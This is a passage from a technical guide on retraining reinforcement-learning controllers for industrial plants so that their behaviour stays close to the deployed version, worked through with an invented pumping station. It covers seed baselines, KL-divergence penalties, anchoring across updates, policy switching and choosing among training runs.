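The number of acceptable responses rises from 190 to 192, but the candidate fails four tests that the deployed controller passed, so $C_{\text{acceptable}}$ is 186/190, or 0.98. $C_{\text{same}}$ is 130/190, or 0.68. The controller that starts B first would have a very low $C_{\text{same}}$, because nearly every test needs at least one pump.

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) shows how much the measured loss depends on the definition of success. It counts the queries that stopped working when newer search programs replaced an old one. On one set of questions, the replacements failed on 1.9–2.4% of the queries where the old program had succeeded, if success meant finding at least one relevant passage in the top ten results. The figure was 12.3–17.3% if success meant finding every relevant passage. The old program had fewer successes under the stricter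 definition, 2,432 instead of 6,484, so the two percentages describe different sets of queries.

Listing the tests whose results changed is more useful than comparing totals, and it can also expose faults in the test software. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) tests programs that predict how an environment will change. Repairing a fault in its test setup moved overall accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but the effect was clear in the results of individual tests. Engineers who compare two controllers should therefore use the same simulator version for both and record it.

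Predicting new errors from a simple signal, such as the KL divergence between the old and new versions, would take less work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with language models on six benchmarks and six updates, and found that no signal was best across tasks or updates. The new model's confidence predicted new errors best on multiple-choice questions, while signals that compared the two versions helped more often on hard mathematics and programming. Plant controllers may be easier to predict, but an engineer with a simulator can run both versions and see which tests fail.

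### The seed baseline

A candidate may act differently because the plant has changed or because of randomness in training. The *seed baseline* is the behavioural divergence between training runs that differ only in their random seed, so it shows how much difference chance alone produces.

Hussing and colleagues give a formal version, which they call behavioural consistency. For a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and any measure $D$ of the difference between two policies in a state,

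$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)},\,\pi^{(j)} \sim \mathcal{A}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{(j)}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]\Big]$$

The measure is the average difference between how two independently trained policies act in the same state, taken over states and over pairs of training runs. The states are drawn from $\mu$, the mixture of states that policies from this training procedure visit when they run, so differences in states that no policy reaches do not count. Hussing and colleagues warn that a low value is worthless by itself, since a procedure that always produced the same useless policy would score zero, the best possible value.

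For an update, the engineers need two sets of runs. They train several policies on the old data or simulator and several on the new, with a different seed each time, and compare all of them on one shared set of states. This gives three averages, $D_{\text{old}}$ between pairs of old-data runs, $D_{\text{new}}$ between pairs of new-data runs, and $D_{\text{cross}}$ between one run of each kind. The effect of the new data is roughly

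$$E = D_{\text{cross}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{old}} + D_{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here are two invented cases, using the share of states in which the actions differ:

| | Mostly chance | Mostly the changed plant |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{\text{old}}$ | 12% | 2% |
| $D_{\text{new}}$ | 14% | 2% |
| $D_{\text{cross}}$ | 15% | 15% |
| $E$ | 2% | 13% |

The 15% figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases. In the "mostly chance" case, retraining with another seed might give a candidate much closer to the deployed controller. In the other case it probably wouldn't, because every run on the new data has changed the controller in a similar way. That change may still be unnecessary. When two behaviours perform almost equally well, a slight change in the plant can alter which one is better, so the retrained controller may behave very differently for almost no gain.

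Operators may notice a large change even when $E$ is small. Suppose half the old-data runs start pump A first and half start pump B first, and the same is true of the new-data runs. $E$ is then zero, but if the deployed controller starts A and the candidate starts B, the two disagree whenever one pump is enough. The engineers should therefore also report the divergence between the deployed controller and the candidate, because that is the change operators will face, and the seed baseline only helps to explain it.

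The old-data runs have to reproduce the way the company trains. If it continues training from the deployed controller's weights, the fair comparison is to continue training from those weights on the old data for just as long, because policies keep changing during training even when nothing else does. Comparing the deployed controller with fresh old-data runs is also a useful check. If it differs from them far more than they differ from each other, the software may have changed since it was trained, or the company may have picked it from several runs for its high score, which would make it atypical.

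The number of training runs matters more than the number of comparisons. Five runs of each kind give 25 cross pairs, but these pairs share runs, so they are not 25 independent results. Shuffling the "old" and "new" labels and recalculating $E$ can test whether the original value could be due to chance. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so if the old and new runs did not differ, the true division would have a 1 in 126 chance of giving the largest $E$. With three runs of each kind there are only ten divisions, so this chance cannot be lower than 1 in 10.

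Each policy also needs to be tested over many simulated days, because the same controller's performance can vary from day to day. Clary and colleagues point out that running a trained policy more often takes far less computation than training new ones. A company that can't do ten training runs could at least train two or three controllers on the old data to see roughly how large chance differences are.

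Irankhah and Arif used a similar baseline for their search programs. On one set of questions, slight changes to the old program's settings broke 20 and 23 of its 1,600 successes. The replacement programs broke 63 to 97, so the ordinary effect of adjusting a setting would not explain most of those failures.

### Choosing states, weights and limits

An average can hide the situations in which operators most need to know what the controller will do. Suppose the engineers at the pumping station replay 1,000 decisions, about ten days of operation:

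| Situation | Decisions | Same action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 960 | 941 | 98% |
| Heavy demand | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

The overall figure looks reassuring because routine decisions make up 96% of the log. If the two situations count equally, agreement is only 74%. More generally, if heavy demand has weight $w$ and routine operation has the rest, agreement in per cent is

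$$98(1 - w) + 50w = 98 - 48w$$

Whether 96.1% or 74% is the more useful figure depends on what it is for. Weighting by frequency shows operators how often they will see a difference. A higher weight for heavy demand makes sense if a mistake then could leave the town short of water. The engineers should choose the weight before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that makes the candidate look good. They should also report each situation separately, since no single weight will suit every purpose.

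*REDIRECT* (2026), which describes a quick way to remove an unwanted habit from a robot controller, measures the change in the robot's actions separately for each phase of a task. In one test, the method changed the actions by an average of 7.44% in a phase labelled "branch" and 3.05% in one labelled "tail". Another method, which suppressed the habit, changed them by 4.93% and 11.16% respectively. A single average for each method would have hidden that the first changed the actions more in the branch phase and the second changed them more in the tail phase.

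Agreement rates are uncertain when they come from a small group of decisions. If the two controllers match on 20 decisions out of 40, a standard 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 35% to 65%. Even that is too narrow here, because the 40 decisions cover only ten hours and may come from three or four busy mornings. Ten more days of logs would help less than simulating a wider range of heavy-demand days, including some the plant has not yet had.

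The log also leaves out states that only the candidate would reach, so the engineers should add states from simulated runs of the candidate. States slightly off the usual path are useful too. Codevilla and colleagues found that steering errors on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side predicted driving quality better than errors on forward-camera images did, probably because the side views resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. For a plant, engineers could lower the recorded tank level by a few points and compare the controllers' actions again, as long as the altered state is physically possible. They should also group the situations just before past takeovers separately, because operators have learned to step in there.

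Limits on the differences should be based on what operators would notice and what would bring the plant closer to an alarm. The experiments on updates described earlier did not measure how large a change in a plant controller operators notice, so engineers will have to ask the operators or test them on a simulator. Agreement per decision is a poor basis for such a limit. The candidate described earlier starts the first pump an hour sooner than operators expect. If the pump starts once a day, the two controllers disagree on only four of the day's 96 decisions, so they agree on 95.8%. A limit on timing, such as "the first pump starts within 15 minutes of when the deployed controller would start it", would catch the change.

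## Training the replacement to stay close to the deployed controller

Ordinary retraining aims for the highest return, so the candidate resembles the deployed controller only by luck. Engineers can instead train the candidate to resemble it. Most methods for doing this penalize the candidate for departing from a fixed policy, called the *anchor*. For an update, the obvious anchor is the deployed controller.

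### Starting from the deployed weights

In the simplest method, engineers start the candidate from the deployed controller's weights, train it on the updated simulator and stop when the return levels off. The candidate acts exactly like the deployed controller at first, and after a short run it may still do so in most states, although nothing in the training explicitly keeps it close.

But the old weights influence training only at the start. If starting pump B first now saves a little electricity, training will move the policy towards B to the extent that the saving shows up in its estimates. If starting either pump first is exactly as good, churn can still move the policy from A to B, as in any other training run.

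A temporary penalty has a similar weakness. In *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019) discuss an earlier method called kickstarting, which penalizes departures from a "teacher" policy early in training and then reduces the penalty to zero. They conclude from their analysis that a learner that isn't permanently required to resemble the teacher does best by eventually acting independently.

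After training, engineers can also move the new network's weights partway back towards the old ones. Irankhah and Arif describe a 2024 method by Schumann and colleagues that interpolates between the two sets of weights to reduce new errors while keeping most of the gains. For a controller, this is worth trying only if the new network started from the old one's weights, because separately trained networks can encode the same behaviour in different weights. A network with weights halfway between the two also won't necessarily behave halfway between them, so engineers would have to test it like any other candidate.

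### Penalizing departures

With a penalty, the old policy influences every step of training:

1. The engineers freeze a copy of the deployed controller.
2. The candidate runs the simulated plant.
3. In each state it reaches, the program calculates the action probabilities of both policies.
4. The program subtracts $\alpha$ times their KL divergence from the reward.
5. It trains the candidate on the reduced reward.

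Hussing and colleagues give the standard objective, in which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the anchor:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. In one state, let $Q(a)$ be the return to expect after action $a$, less any later penalties. The program has to choose probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximize

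$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

The solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential factor:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for $Q(a)$, which gives $Q(a) = \alpha\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} + \alpha\ln Z$. Put that into the expression to be maximized, and the old probabilities cancel:

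$$\alpha \ln Z - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity for language models, which developers often train with this penalty.

For two pumps, the formula says that the old odds are multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in value:

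$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}\; e^{(Q(B)-Q(A))/\alpha}$$

Suppose one pump is enough, and the deployed controller starts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After retraining:

| Value of A | Value of B | $\alpha$ | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 10.0 | Any | 0.90 |
| 10.0 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 10.0 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
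| 10.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

With the penalty, the retrained controller is therefore more likely to choose the old action unless the advantage of the new one, B, exceeds $\alpha \ln 9$. This threshold is 0.22 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 1.1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Engineers can choose $\alpha$ by deciding how much extra return would justify a new starting order and dividing that amount by 2.2 ($\ln 9$). If they later rescale the reward, they have to rescale $\alpha$ too.

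The first row covers the invented station's original problem. Identical pumps have equal values, so A keeps its probability of 0.9 under any penalty, however small. In practice the program only has estimates of those values. If an error makes B look 0.2 better and $\alpha$ is 0.1, A's probability drops to 0.55 even though the pumps are identical. The penalty therefore has to be large compared with the errors in the estimates.

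If the controller samples its actions, a 0.55 probability of starting A first could be worse for operators than always starting B first, because the order would vary from day to day. If the controller always takes its most likely action, A still starts first every time and the operators notice no change.

If the deployed controller never starts B, then $\pi_{\text{old}}(B)$ is zero and the candidate can never start B either, however large the gain. Nazari and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the old policy. If B then has a probability of 0.01 and the alternative 0.99, B becomes the preferred choice when its advantage exceeds $4.6\alpha$.

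For valves, the candidate's position usually ends up between the old position and the best one. Suppose both policies draw the valve position from normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance between their means. If the return also falls with the square of the distance from the best position, the candidate's mean is a weighted average of the old position and the best one. With equal weights, an old opening of 40% and a best opening of 50% give a new mean opening of 45%.

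Engineers may be able to reach such a compromise without retraining. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) combines a frozen policy with a second source of guidance, called a prior, while the controller is running. The paper shows that, for policies that output a Gaussian distribution and always use its mean as the action, this gives the same actions as adaptation with a KL penalty. In simulated robot tasks, the combination beat the frozen policy in some cases, matched it in others and did worse in the rest. When the prior was poor, the combination stayed near the frozen policy, while two simpler methods collapsed.

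A stronger penalty reduces performance. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) varies the weight of a penalty that keeps a simulated controller close to a nominal one. Without the penalty, the controller had the lowest task cost but strayed far from the nominal behaviour. As the weight increased, the controller stayed closer to that behaviour and the task cost rose.

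The penalty may also protect against errors in the simulator. Language-model developers use it partly because optimizing too far can take a model outside the range where its learned reward is reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Similarly, engineers have usually checked a plant simulator most thoroughly under the conditions that the deployed controller produces, so a candidate that stays near those conditions has fewer chances to exploit the simulator's errors.

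### Limiting the divergence

With a penalty, engineers don't know how different the candidate will be until they have trained it. With a hard limit, they choose the largest acceptable divergence $\delta$ and let the program find the penalty that achieves it. Nazari and colleagues do this with a multiplier $\lambda$, which plays the part of $\alpha$. After each batch of simulated runs, the program measures the divergence $D$ and adjusts the multiplier by a small step $\eta$:

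$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(D - \delta)\big)$$

The penalty grows while the candidate is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

They tested the method on grids where a simulated agent had to reach a target. In one test they trained a teacher, then changed the rules so that the agent could jump over some walls for a small penalty. Without a limit on divergence from the teacher, the retrained agent took a very different route, with a divergence of about 0.89. With a limit of 0.3, it found another route with a divergence of about 0.23.

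In a second test, the teacher zigzagged and the best route was a straight line. With the limit alone, the agent still chose partly at random and its reward fluctuated. Nazari and colleagues added a target for randomness and capped the penalty in the states with the largest disagreement, so the agent could depart completely from the teacher in a few places. The agent kept two of the teacher's detours with the cap at the 95th percentile of disagreement, one at the 85th and 80th, and none at the 75th and 70th. At the 90th, it never settled on a route. A small change in a setting can therefore remove a whole manoeuvre, which operators would notice much more than a slight change everywhere.

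A limit can also block changes that a penalty would allow. In the pump example, a limit of 0.3 on the divergence in that state would keep A's probability above 0.6 however good B became. A controller that always takes its most likely action would then never start B first, which could be expensive if A had worn badly. Engineers can find such cases by looking at where the constrained candidate's returns differ most from those of a candidate trained without a limit.

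An average limit has the opposite problem, because it allows large changes in rare situations. If heavy demand accounts for 4% of decisions and the average divergence may reach 0.05, the candidate could use up the whole allowance during heavy demand, with a divergence of 1.25 there and none anywhere else. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instead applies a KL limit in every state, relative to a policy that represents human interventions. For bell-curve policies, this also limits the distance between the average actions. If both curves have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the limit is $\epsilon$,

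$$|\mu - \mu_{\text{old}}| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

With $\sigma$ at 2 percentage points and $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the average valve position can't move by more than 2 points in any state. Engineers can explain that limit to operators more easily than an average KL divergence.

### Copying only the responses that worked

A penalty on all departures also preserves the old controller's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues compared three ways of retraining a classifier that treat old mistakes differently. All three add a term to the usual training loss $L$, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the true label:

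$$L_c = L(x, y, h_2) + \lambda_c\, \mathcal{D}$$

Here $h_1$ is the old model, $h_2$ the new one, $y$ the true label for case $x$, and $\lambda_c$ the weight of the added term $\mathcal{D}$. The three versions are:

| Penalty | Added term $\mathcal{D}$ | When it applies | What it pulls the new model towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-error | $\mathbf{1}(h_1(x)=y)\,L(x,y,h_2)$ | Old model was right | The true label |
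| Imitation | $L(x,h_1,h_2)$ | Always | The old model's probabilities |
| Strict imitation | $\mathbf{1}(h_1(x)=y)\,L(x,h_1,h_2)$ | Old model was right | The old model's probabilities |

The new-error penalty simply gives extra weight to cases that the old model got right. With $\lambda_c$ at 1, those cases count double.

Suppose a patient survived and the old model had given survival a probability of 0.55, so its prediction was barely right. The new-error penalty pushes the new model's probability of survival towards 1, while both kinds of imitation pull it towards 0.55. If the patient had died, plain imitation would still pull that probability towards 0.55, so the new model would learn the old model's mistake.

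The new-error penalty gave the best combination of accuracy and compatibility in all three fields that Bansal and colleagues tested (reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital). They explain that imitating the old model relies on its probabilities being trustworthy, and their old model had been trained on only 200 examples. As they increased the penalty's weight, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but performance later fell more steeply. An engineer can train candidates with several weights and look for the point where performance starts to fall faster.

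Copying correct answers can work better when the old model is stronger. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained image classifiers to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Their method imitates the old model only where it was right, and also learns from a second model trained independently on all the categories. A bias added during training leaves more room around the old categories. On one set of images, new errors fell from 14.04% of the test cases to 9.26%, and overall errors fell slightly, from 39.12% to about 38.6%. On a larger set, one version of the method cut new errors from 9.15% to 6.02%, but overall errors rose from 32.88% to 34.12%. Another version had nearly as few new errors, 6.09%, without raising overall errors.

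Engineers might prefer to rule out new errors completely. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that set a limit, which could be zero, on the rate of new errors. But to train a model, they relaxed the limit into a penalty that encourages the new model to imitate the old one.

Engineers can also give extra weight to the cases that matter most to particular users. Martinez and colleagues increased the penalty on cases like those in a user's history, then measured the area under each user's curve of accuracy against compatibility. In a test with students' answers, the best weighting improved this area by about 300% for one user, but the median gain among the ten users was about 10%, and three did slightly worse. The users whose cases differed most from everyone else's tended to gain most. For a plant, the comparable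 step would be giving more weight to situations in which operators leave the controller unsupervised.

Bansal's ranking of the penalties doesn't carry over directly to controllers. At the pumping station, starting A first and starting B first are both correct, so a penalty for new errors doesn't affect which one the candidate starts. Strict imitation would keep A first. Engineers therefore have a reason to copy the old response, even though copying performed worse in Bansal's experiments.

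A selective version for a plant could work as follows:

1. Run the deployed controller through the disturbance tests and mark each response as acceptable or not.
2. Store the states from the acceptable runs, with the actions the controller chose.
3. While training the candidate, penalize departures from those actions in those states.
4. Leave out the states that led to unacceptable results.

The last step requires care because the bad decision may come long before the bad result. If the tank is too low at 7 a.m. because of a choice made at 11 p.m., and the engineers remove only the states around 7 a.m., the candidate will still copy the mistake. They should remove all the states back to the point where a different action could still have prevented the shortage.

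### Leaving the old policy in charge of some situations

Instead of training one policy to resemble another, engineers can run both and switch between them. Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, did this at Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, where a router decides which program should handle each spoken request. They trained one model to reproduce the existing router's choices and another to increase user satisfaction. For each kind of request, they measured how often the second model already agreed with the existing router and set a minimum rate of agreement. If agreement was too low, the system sent some requests to the reproducing model at random. The share it sent was

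$$p = \frac{\tilde\kappa - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the measured agreement and $\tilde\kappa$ is the minimum. If the learning model agrees 80% of the time and the minimum is 90%, half the requests go to the reproducing model. The combined agreement is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80%, or 90%, as long as the reproducing model copies the old router perfectly.

Randomly switching between the old and new policies works for Alexa because each user makes a separate request. In a plant, the controller would respond to the same conditions sometimes in the old way and sometimes in the new way, which operators would find hard to learn. Plant engineers should base the switch on a condition operators can see. For example, the old policy could run the station on ordinary days, and the new one could take over when demand exceeds a stated level.

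The engineers would need to add a margin around the switching level, so that demand hovering near it doesn't cause repeated switching. They should also train the new policy with the switch in place. The old policy may leave the tank fairly empty overnight because it has learned to refill it in the morning. A new policy trained only from a full tank may handle the handover badly.

Operators would then have one new region to learn and could rely on their experience everywhere else. But a switch can't correct a fault in the regions that keep the old policy, and if every update added a region, the rules would soon be hard to remember.

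### An adjustable setting

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose how far a controller may depart from the old behaviour while it is running. All three worked at Siemens, and they had industrial control in mind. Their method, LION, learns from recorded data in three stages. It trains a network to copy the old controller, then several networks to predict how the plant responds, then a policy that receives a setting $d$ between 0 and 1 along with the state. During training, the program draws $d$ at random and rewards the policy according to

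$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[d\,r_t - (1-d)\,(a_t - a_t^{\text{old}})^2\Big]$$

The policy is trained only to imitate at $d = 0$ and only to maximize reward at $d = 1$. Because the penalty uses squared distance instead of KL divergence, it also works when both policies are deterministic. The program draws values of $d$ near 0 and 1 most often because the extremes are harder to learn than intermediate values.

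The researchers tested LION on 16 sets of records from a simulated industrial system with hidden variables and delayed effects. The distance from the old controller grew steadily with $d$, and performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell. A cautious user could raise $d$ by 0.05 at a time and stop when performance dropped. In the three cases reported, this strategy stopped at 0.2, 0.35 and 1.0, so engineers couldn't have picked one good setting in advance for all three.

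They also trained separate policies with another method at slightly different penalty settings, and these often behaved very differently from one another. Engineers who train several candidates to find the best $\alpha$ could run into the same problem, so they have to measure how close each candidate is to the deployed controller rather than assume that a larger penalty has produced a closer one.

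The experiment had no human users. An operator who could change the setting at any time would have to learn how the controller behaves at each value, and colleagues on the next shift might not know the setting had changed. In a plant, it would be safer for engineers to adjust the setting during commissioning, agree on a value with the operators and then lock it.

### When the anchor is a poor guide

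An anchor passes on the old controller's mistakes, and the most confident mistakes are the hardest to remove. If the deployed controller gives a bad action a probability of 0.9, the better action needs an advantage of $2.2\alpha$ to overtake it, and at 0.999 it needs $6.9\alpha$. An anchor also passes on the old controller's uncertainty. When Nazari and colleagues gave the teacher random actions in many states, the agents that learned from it had less predictable results and earned slightly less reward on average.

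Equipment changes can also make the anchor wrong or undefined. Suppose a valve is replaced with one that lets through twice as much at every opening. The new valve needs to open only 20% to give the flow the old one gave at 40%, but a penalty on valve position would pull the candidate toward 40%. The engineers should convert the old actions into flows and penalize differences in flow. If they add a third pump, the old policy has no probability for it, so they have to assign one or remove the penalty from decisions that involve the new pump.

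A different problem is that retraining can change the controller's behaviour in rare situations despite the penalty. In the exact solution, a state's rarity doesn't matter, because the reward and the penalty both count each time the plant reaches it. But a neural network only approximates that solution, and it uses the same weights for every state. Updates based on thousands of quiet nights can change its response to a burst main, and the few burst mains in the training data contribute too little to the penalty to change it back.

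Swazinna and colleagues ran into a related problem when they penalized departures only in the states that their simulated runs reached. At $d = 0$ the policy was supposed to reproduce the recorded behaviour, but it drifted into states that were not in the records and behaved differently. They then added a second penalty for departures in the recorded states. Plant engineers could similarly penalize departures on a stored collection of rare events, including simulated ones, in every round of training. In the earlier log with 960 routine decisions and 40 under heavy demand, each heavy-demand decision would need 24 times the weight of a routine one for the two situations to count equally.

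### Anchoring to the latest version or to a fixed one

After several updates, engineers must choose which version to use as the anchor. Operators know the latest version best, but if each update is anchored to the one before, small changes can add up. Suppose B is permanently better than A by 0.2, perhaps because A has worn slightly, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Each update then multiplies the existing odds of B by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. After $n$ updates, the result is the same as one update with a penalty of $\alpha/n$, so five updates with an apparently strict penalty of 0.5 are equivalent to one with a penalty of 0.1.

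Random errors also add up when each update is anchored to the latest version. Suppose the pumps are identical, but each update's estimate of the difference between them is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, one such error has practically no chance of making B the more likely choice, but after 25 updates the chance is about 14%. If each update is anchored to the original version instead, its error disappears at the next update and the chance stays negligible. At the rate that Liveline's figures would allow, 25 updates would take less than two and a half years.

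A hard limit doesn't prevent the controller from drifting over many updates if the engineers apply it only to the latest change. A valve that may move 2 points per update can move 20 points in ten updates.

Kachuee and colleagues provide some real evidence on drift. They ran four weekly updates in a test with about 6 million customers, with a minimum agreement of 90% for each kind of request. The reproducing model stayed fixed on the original router throughout, and only the learning model changed. These were the estimates for each version:

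| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original router | 98.06% | 98.01% | 97.75% | 97.71% |
| Estimated reward | 93.37% | 93.41% | 93.88% | 93.75% |

The drift was small, and four updates are too few to show whether it would have levelled off. Because the reproducing model was fixed, agreement couldn't fall far. But the plan for normal use was to update that model too, less often than the learning model, so that it would gradually absorb the new behaviour. The guaranteed minimum would then apply to agreement with the updated model rather than the original. In the worst case, four successive updates that each changed a different 10% of decisions would leave only 60% agreement with the original.

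A fixed anchor prevents this accumulation, but the original policy becomes a worse guide as the plant changes, and the penalty holds back more of the useful changes. Operators' expectations also change. If operators have worked with version 5 for a year, an update that pulls the controller back towards version 1 may surprise them as much as any other change.

Engineers can use both anchors together. In *Multi-Preference Actor Critic*, Durugkar, Hausknecht and colleagues (2019) combine a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy with one for departing from a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. Each penalty has its own limit and a multiplier that adjusts automatically. They wanted to speed up learning within one training run, but the method could also work across releases. They warn that if the limits are too tight or contradict each other, the multipliers can grow until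 the penalties outweigh the reward, which happened occasionally when they used human demonstrations in video games.

With a penalty $\alpha_L$ relative to the latest version and $\alpha_F$ relative to a fixed one, the exponential formula gives a useful result. If B's advantage $\Delta$ stays the same, the odds of B eventually settle at

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{fixed}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{fixed}}(A)}\; e^{\Delta/\alpha_F}$$

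The fixed anchor alone determines how far the policy can move in the long run, while the latest-version penalty slows it down along the way. For an advantage of 0.2 and a starting probability of 0.9, the probability of A is:

| Anchor | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version, $\alpha_L = 0.5$ | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Fixed version, $\alpha_F = 0.5$ | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
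| Both, 0.5 each | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The version that operators were last formally trained on is a sensible fixed anchor, because their simulator and instructions describe it. The engineers should measure each candidate's divergence from both that version and the deployed one. When the limit on divergence from the anchor starts to restrict useful changes, the engineers can release those changes together, retrain the operators and make the new version the fixed anchor.

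## Making independent training runs agree

A penalty for departing from the deployed controller helps only if that controller is worth copying. When engineers train a plant's first learned controller, there is nothing to copy, and after a major rebuild the old policy may be so outdated that copying it would do more harm than good. In both cases they have to train from scratch, and much of the behaviour operators have to learn then depends on chance. Training from scratch again a year later may produce different behaviour.

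### Breaking ties in the reward

At the invented pumping station, "A first" and "B first" earn the same reward. The engineers can break the tie by adding a small penalty for starting B while A is off, so that "A first" earns more in every run.

A penalty for starting B while A is off doesn't determine which pump stops first. After heavy demand both pumps are running, and when demand eases the controller can stop either one. If it stops A, B runs alone but didn't start while A was off, so the penalty doesn't apply and the tie remains. A better rule applies a penalty $c$ for every 15-minute period in which B runs without A. This determines which pump starts first and which stops first, leaving a single best choice among the 1,024 tied sequences described earlier.

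Running B alone for one period lowers the return by $c$, so this penalty has to be large compared with the errors in training. Suppose the error in the program's estimate of the difference between the pumps is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a penalty of 0.2, B still looks better in a given state about 16% of the time. With a penalty of 0.4, this falls to about 2%. But the controller will also fail to switch to B when B's real advantage is smaller than $c$. If A wears until B would be better by 0.3 per period, a penalty of 0.4 keeps A running.

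Engineers can only break the ties they know about. Identical equipment is easy to list, but it is harder to foresee that one run will start the first pump at 40% full and another at 44%. Engineers could train a few controllers, look for situations where the controllers act differently, and add a penalty for the response they don't want. If the list of penalties grows long, they are more or less writing the controller by hand.

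Always starting A first also wears A out sooner. If the owner wants even wear, the reward can favour A in odd weeks and B in even weeks, as long as the controller receives the week number and the operators know the rota.

### Averaging several runs

Another approach is to train several controllers and average their action probabilities. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the expected squared error when $k$ predictors are averaged:

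$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = \big(1 + \rho(k-1)\big)\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error of one predictor and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two predictors. Averaging five predictors cuts the expected squared error to 20% if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the correlation is 0.5.

The formula assumes that errors scatter around a correct answer, but a tie has no correct answer. If each run is equally likely to settle on A or B, the average of five runs is also equally likely to favour either. Averaging helps more when the runs already lean one way. If 70% of runs settle firmly on A, a majority of five does so 84% of the time. Two separately trained groups of five then agree 73% of the time, compared with 58% for two single runs.

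A combined controller can also behave worse than any of its members. For example, three controllers might each fill the tank in one long run, the first at night, the second in the morning and the third in the afternoon. At any hour, two of the three vote to leave the pumps off, so the pumps stay off. The tank drains until it is low enough for a second controller to vote to turn a pump on.

Engineers can train a new network to copy the average, a technique called distillation, so that they run and maintain one network instead of five. The copy has the same problems as the average, and it can also vary with the random seed used to train it. None of the original controllers behaved exactly like the average or the copy, so tests of the originals don't show that the copy is safe.

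### Choosing among several runs

If engineers pick one of the runs instead, they at least install a controller that training optimized as a whole. They can train several candidates with different seeds, reject any that miss the performance or safety requirements, and install the acceptable one closest to the deployed controller. Even if an old policy is too outdated to be an anchor in training, engineers can still compare candidates with it in situations where its behaviour makes sense.

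For a first deployment, a team could choose the candidate closest to how operators run the plant by hand. Or it could choose the one with the smallest average distance from the other candidates, since a future training run is more likely to produce a typical controller than an unusual one.

The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of ties. If each run settles every tie at random, with two equally likely outcomes, these are the runs needed for a 95% chance that at least one matches the deployed controller on all of them:

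| Independent ties | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 5 | 95 |

It therefore makes sense to break the known ties in the reward and use selection for the few that remain.

A few runs can also give a false impression of how much the controllers vary. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 20 training runs on each of eight simulated tasks. On most tasks, runs beyond the fifth added little to the precision of the average score. On two tasks, however, the uncertainty was larger with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to score alike. A few runs can also hide differences in behaviour. If half of all runs start pump A first, three runs will all choose the same pump a quarter of the time. If one run in ten behaves oddly in some way, three runs will miss it 73% of the time and 20 runs will miss it 12% of the time.

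Clary and colleagues warn that luck affects the result when people pick the highest score. Luck also affects the result when people pick the smallest divergence, so after choosing the closest of 20 candidates, engineers should measure its divergence again on states not used to choose it.

### Replicable reinforcement learning

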